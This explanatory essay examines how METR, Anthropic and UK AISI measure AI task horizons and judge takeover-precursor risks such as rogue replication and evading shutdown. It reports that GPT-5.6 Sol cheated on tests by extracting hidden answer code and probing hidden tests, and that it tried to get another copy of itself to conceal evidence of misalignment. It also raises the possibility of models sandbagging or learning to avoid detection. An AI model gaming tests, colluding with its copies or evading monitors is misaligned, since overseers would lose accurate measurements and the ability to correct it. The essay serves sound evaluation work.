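METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two scenarios in mind, both of which it considers precursors to an AI takeover. In one, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off a rapid increase in capabilities. In the other, called rogue replication, they acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, and they evade shutdown. Either could happen before a company releases a model, so METR tried to estimate an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

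The measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project it forward, METR resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate the model's current horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. METR assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, so it extended the trend in each sample from that date. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR took as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

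A simpler calculation shows how cautious that was. Over about seven months, including the 60 days, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or to about nine hours if it doubled every four. METR also considered other ways to extrapolate, believed that most of them would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its conservative figure.

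METR then had to argue that agents with a 20-hour horizon could not bring about either scenario. These agents would fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as recreating a Flash video game using only what they learn by playing it. METR expected their 80% horizon to be about five hours, a quarter as long, so they would also fail at more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

To work ten times as fast, researchers would have to finish each task in a tenth of the usual time. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. If it takes 15%, the work can go at most about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15), even if the AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents reliable enough to work with very little review. Rogue replication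 would also require reliability, because an agent would have to run a complex operation while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it.

METR also argued that agents do worse in practice than on its tests. Agents that could solve many one-hour coding tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI.

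This is a reasonable case that 20 hours is too short for either scenario, but METR did not say what horizon would be long enough. Nobody can therefore calculate a safety margin or tell whether 25 hours would have been almost as reassuring. The premise about code review could also become false without any change in the horizon, for instance if a company let other AI models review the code or stopped reading it closely.

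### What METR took from OpenAI

METR needed information that only OpenAI had. It listed the company's assurances and stated that it had not verified them independently. Among other things, OpenAI asserted that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model;
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
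- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

If the first or third of these were false, 2 hours 42 minutes could be far too low. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, though METR called its evidence weak.

The 20-hour figure rests partly on confidential information that outsiders cannot check. METR chose the 60-day offset on its own, then received information from OpenAI that METR believed justified 20 hours as a conservative bound. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI also had to approve the report before it was published, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

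METR had not shown that its tests could measure a horizon of 20 hours. To estimate the longest horizon they could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR treats this as a lower bound, so the tests may be able to measure longer horizons.

It did try two longer projects, a text adventure game and a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and estimated that each would take a programmer more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 26%. This supports the claim that the current model's horizon was well short of 20 hours, but two projects are a small sample, and the result does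 not apply to the model's successors.

METR's biggest reservation was about the trend, because METR had been making projections for only about eight months, and a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could have made this projection wrong.

### When models reached the top of the scale

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", as The Decoder (2026) reported. On the same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already explained in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less and that models could complete many of them. Once a model fails at only a few tasks, those few largely determine where its success curve crosses 50%.

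Anthropic's Mythos Preview had therefore passed the projection's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes at about the date it applied to. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this did not refute it. But METR could not tell whether Mythos Preview had also passed 20 hours, and the November 2025 argument gave no grounds for reassurance above that level.

The next measurement was even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

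| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can determine whether an agent meets a 50% success threshold. Suppose an agent attempts ten 20-hour tasks, completes three honestly, fails at three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts.

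The standard method counts cheating as failure. This is sensible if the aim is to measure honest work, since finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the agent could have worked it out. But the agent may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, in which case the method underestimates its ability. In a safety test, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either that the agent could have solved the tasks honestly or that it couldn't, but for Sol it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

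Seven months earlier, METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Marking 14 of 385 runs as cheating reduced the estimate from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. Both figures were so far below 20 hours that the choice did not affect the conclusion. It would have affected the conclusion for Sol, whose confidence interval includes 20 hours even under the standard method.

METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. METR therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

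This argument is weaker than the one from November, when METR measured a new model to check whether the trend still held. This time METR used the trend to judge a model it could not measure, and the trend alone cannot show whether that model departs from it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the test scores, which came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

METR also took some reassurance from Sol's misbehaviour. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI's internal monitoring caught such incidents, which the company reported. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It warned, however, that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR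 says an evaluator would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a safer model from a more secretive one.

### Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours

Anthropic had used task length as a checkpoint before METR made its 20-hour judgement. Its first safety policy, from 2023, tied a higher level of safeguards to early signs that a model could replicate autonomously. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* quotes the threshold Anthropic used for Claude 3, which was a success rate of at least 10% on each of at least half the tasks in a set. A model could meet this with an average success rate of 5%, by succeeding in one of ten attempts at half the tasks and never at the others. IAPS found it hard to relate this threshold to any level of risk to society.

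Anthropic's revised policy replaced an earlier threshold with what the company called a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had downgraded a threshold for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint without explaining why.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the checkpoint was an easier way to rule out two more serious thresholds, both of which are difficult to test for. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do ordinary two- to eight-hour tasks would be unable to do such a researcher's whole job, and so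 would have reached neither threshold.

By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have, or nearly have, security that could protect the model from theft by non-state attackers. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full thresholds. Reaching the checkpoint did not require the company to stop anything.

The policy doesn't explain why Anthropic chose two to eight hours. The passage that sets the checkpoint also doesn't specify a required success rate or how many tasks count as "a wide range". On METR's fitted curve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would complete 56% of two-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. It would therefore reach the checkpoint if Anthropic required a 25% success rate at every length in the range, but not if it required 50%.

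The checkpoint could only clear models that fell short of it, and by early 2026 Anthropic's models were doing tasks longer than that. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol's 11.3 hours as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, which puts Opus 4.6 above the whole two- to eight-hour range on METR's scale. Anthropic therefore needed another way to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate a researcher's job, although exceeding the checkpoint did not show that it could.

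Anthropic turned to written arguments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with procedures for external review. Version 3.4 (2026) kept that structure. The first Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an outside reviewer, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, which does not mean it considered the risk high.

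In its second Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blogger's reading of the report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). When nearly every new model passes a test, the result no longer separates a model that can do a day's work from one that can do a month's. A written case can include other evidence, such as how much a model speeds up the company's own staff. But it takes much more effort to check than a list of tasks (the August report is 186 pages long), and the company writing it wants to release the model.

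### Test budgets as a second cut-off

The tests behind these judgements also limit tokens, turns or time, and evaluators usually count an unfinished run as a failure. Such a failure shows only that the agent could not do the task within the limit. To claim that the agent cannot do the task at all, the evaluator needs evidence that a higher limit would not have helped.

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. UK AISI, the government institute that makes Inspect, got a different result on cyber tasks. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

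The institute's researchers then ran similar comparisons in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. The software told the model whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only acknowledged the answer in the other. The table compares the average gains with the cyber result.

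| Test | Budget before and after, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
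| UK AISI's cyber tasks | 10 million to 50 million | about 8% of tasks newly solved |

These results partly support METR's finding, because gains on software tasks were small at the top of the range. But software testers already use large budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. So the contrast between software and cyber tasks depends partly on where each comparison starts.

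The length of METR's tasks may also help explain why 5 million tokens were nearly enough. UK AISI found, on both METR's software tasks and its own cyber tasks, that the tokens an agent needs rise in proportion to the time a person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take between about 16 million and 40 million. An agent with a budget of 5 million could finish the first but would run out long before finishing the second. Most of the tasks behind METR's measurements took people eight hours or less, so extra tokens may have added little. If so, the finding that 5 million tokens were nearly enough would not carry over to 20-hour tasks.

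The token budget can therefore affect whether a model crosses a threshold, just as a scoring rule can. UK AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon of the most capable models on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Under a policy with an eight-hour threshold, the same model would exceed the threshold only with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the fitted growth trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Projections of future time horizons, such as METR's, may underestimate growth if newer models need larger budgets than the tests allow.

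UK AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the models succeeded too often for their horizons to be calculated. It acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. A low cap is useful for comparing models, since all face the same restriction, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot carry out an attack.

Many attackers can also afford larger budgets. In UK AISI's tests, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A 50% success rate makes sense as a standard for judging whether a model could replace a researcher, whose work has to be dependable, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts costs $200 per success.

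Evaluators can look for the point at which more tokens stop improving a model's performance. On two simulated networks that require long sequences of attacks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and saw no plateau. The early version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested was also still improving at 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on one of these networks and found plateaus for the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. Its plateau is evidence of inability, but the Mythos Preview plateau is not, because that model had completed most of the 32 steps and had little left to gain.

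Even a low plateau applies only to the setup the evaluator used. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex software instead of its own, the model's estimated time horizon fell below one hour, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Results also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, so a test without feedback may underestimate what they could achieve. But McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct, which is generous when the model cannot tell which one to keep.

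UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. Even with a large enough budget, evaluators need to repeat each task. If an agent fails a task in all five runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is still 45%, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring that bound below 5%.
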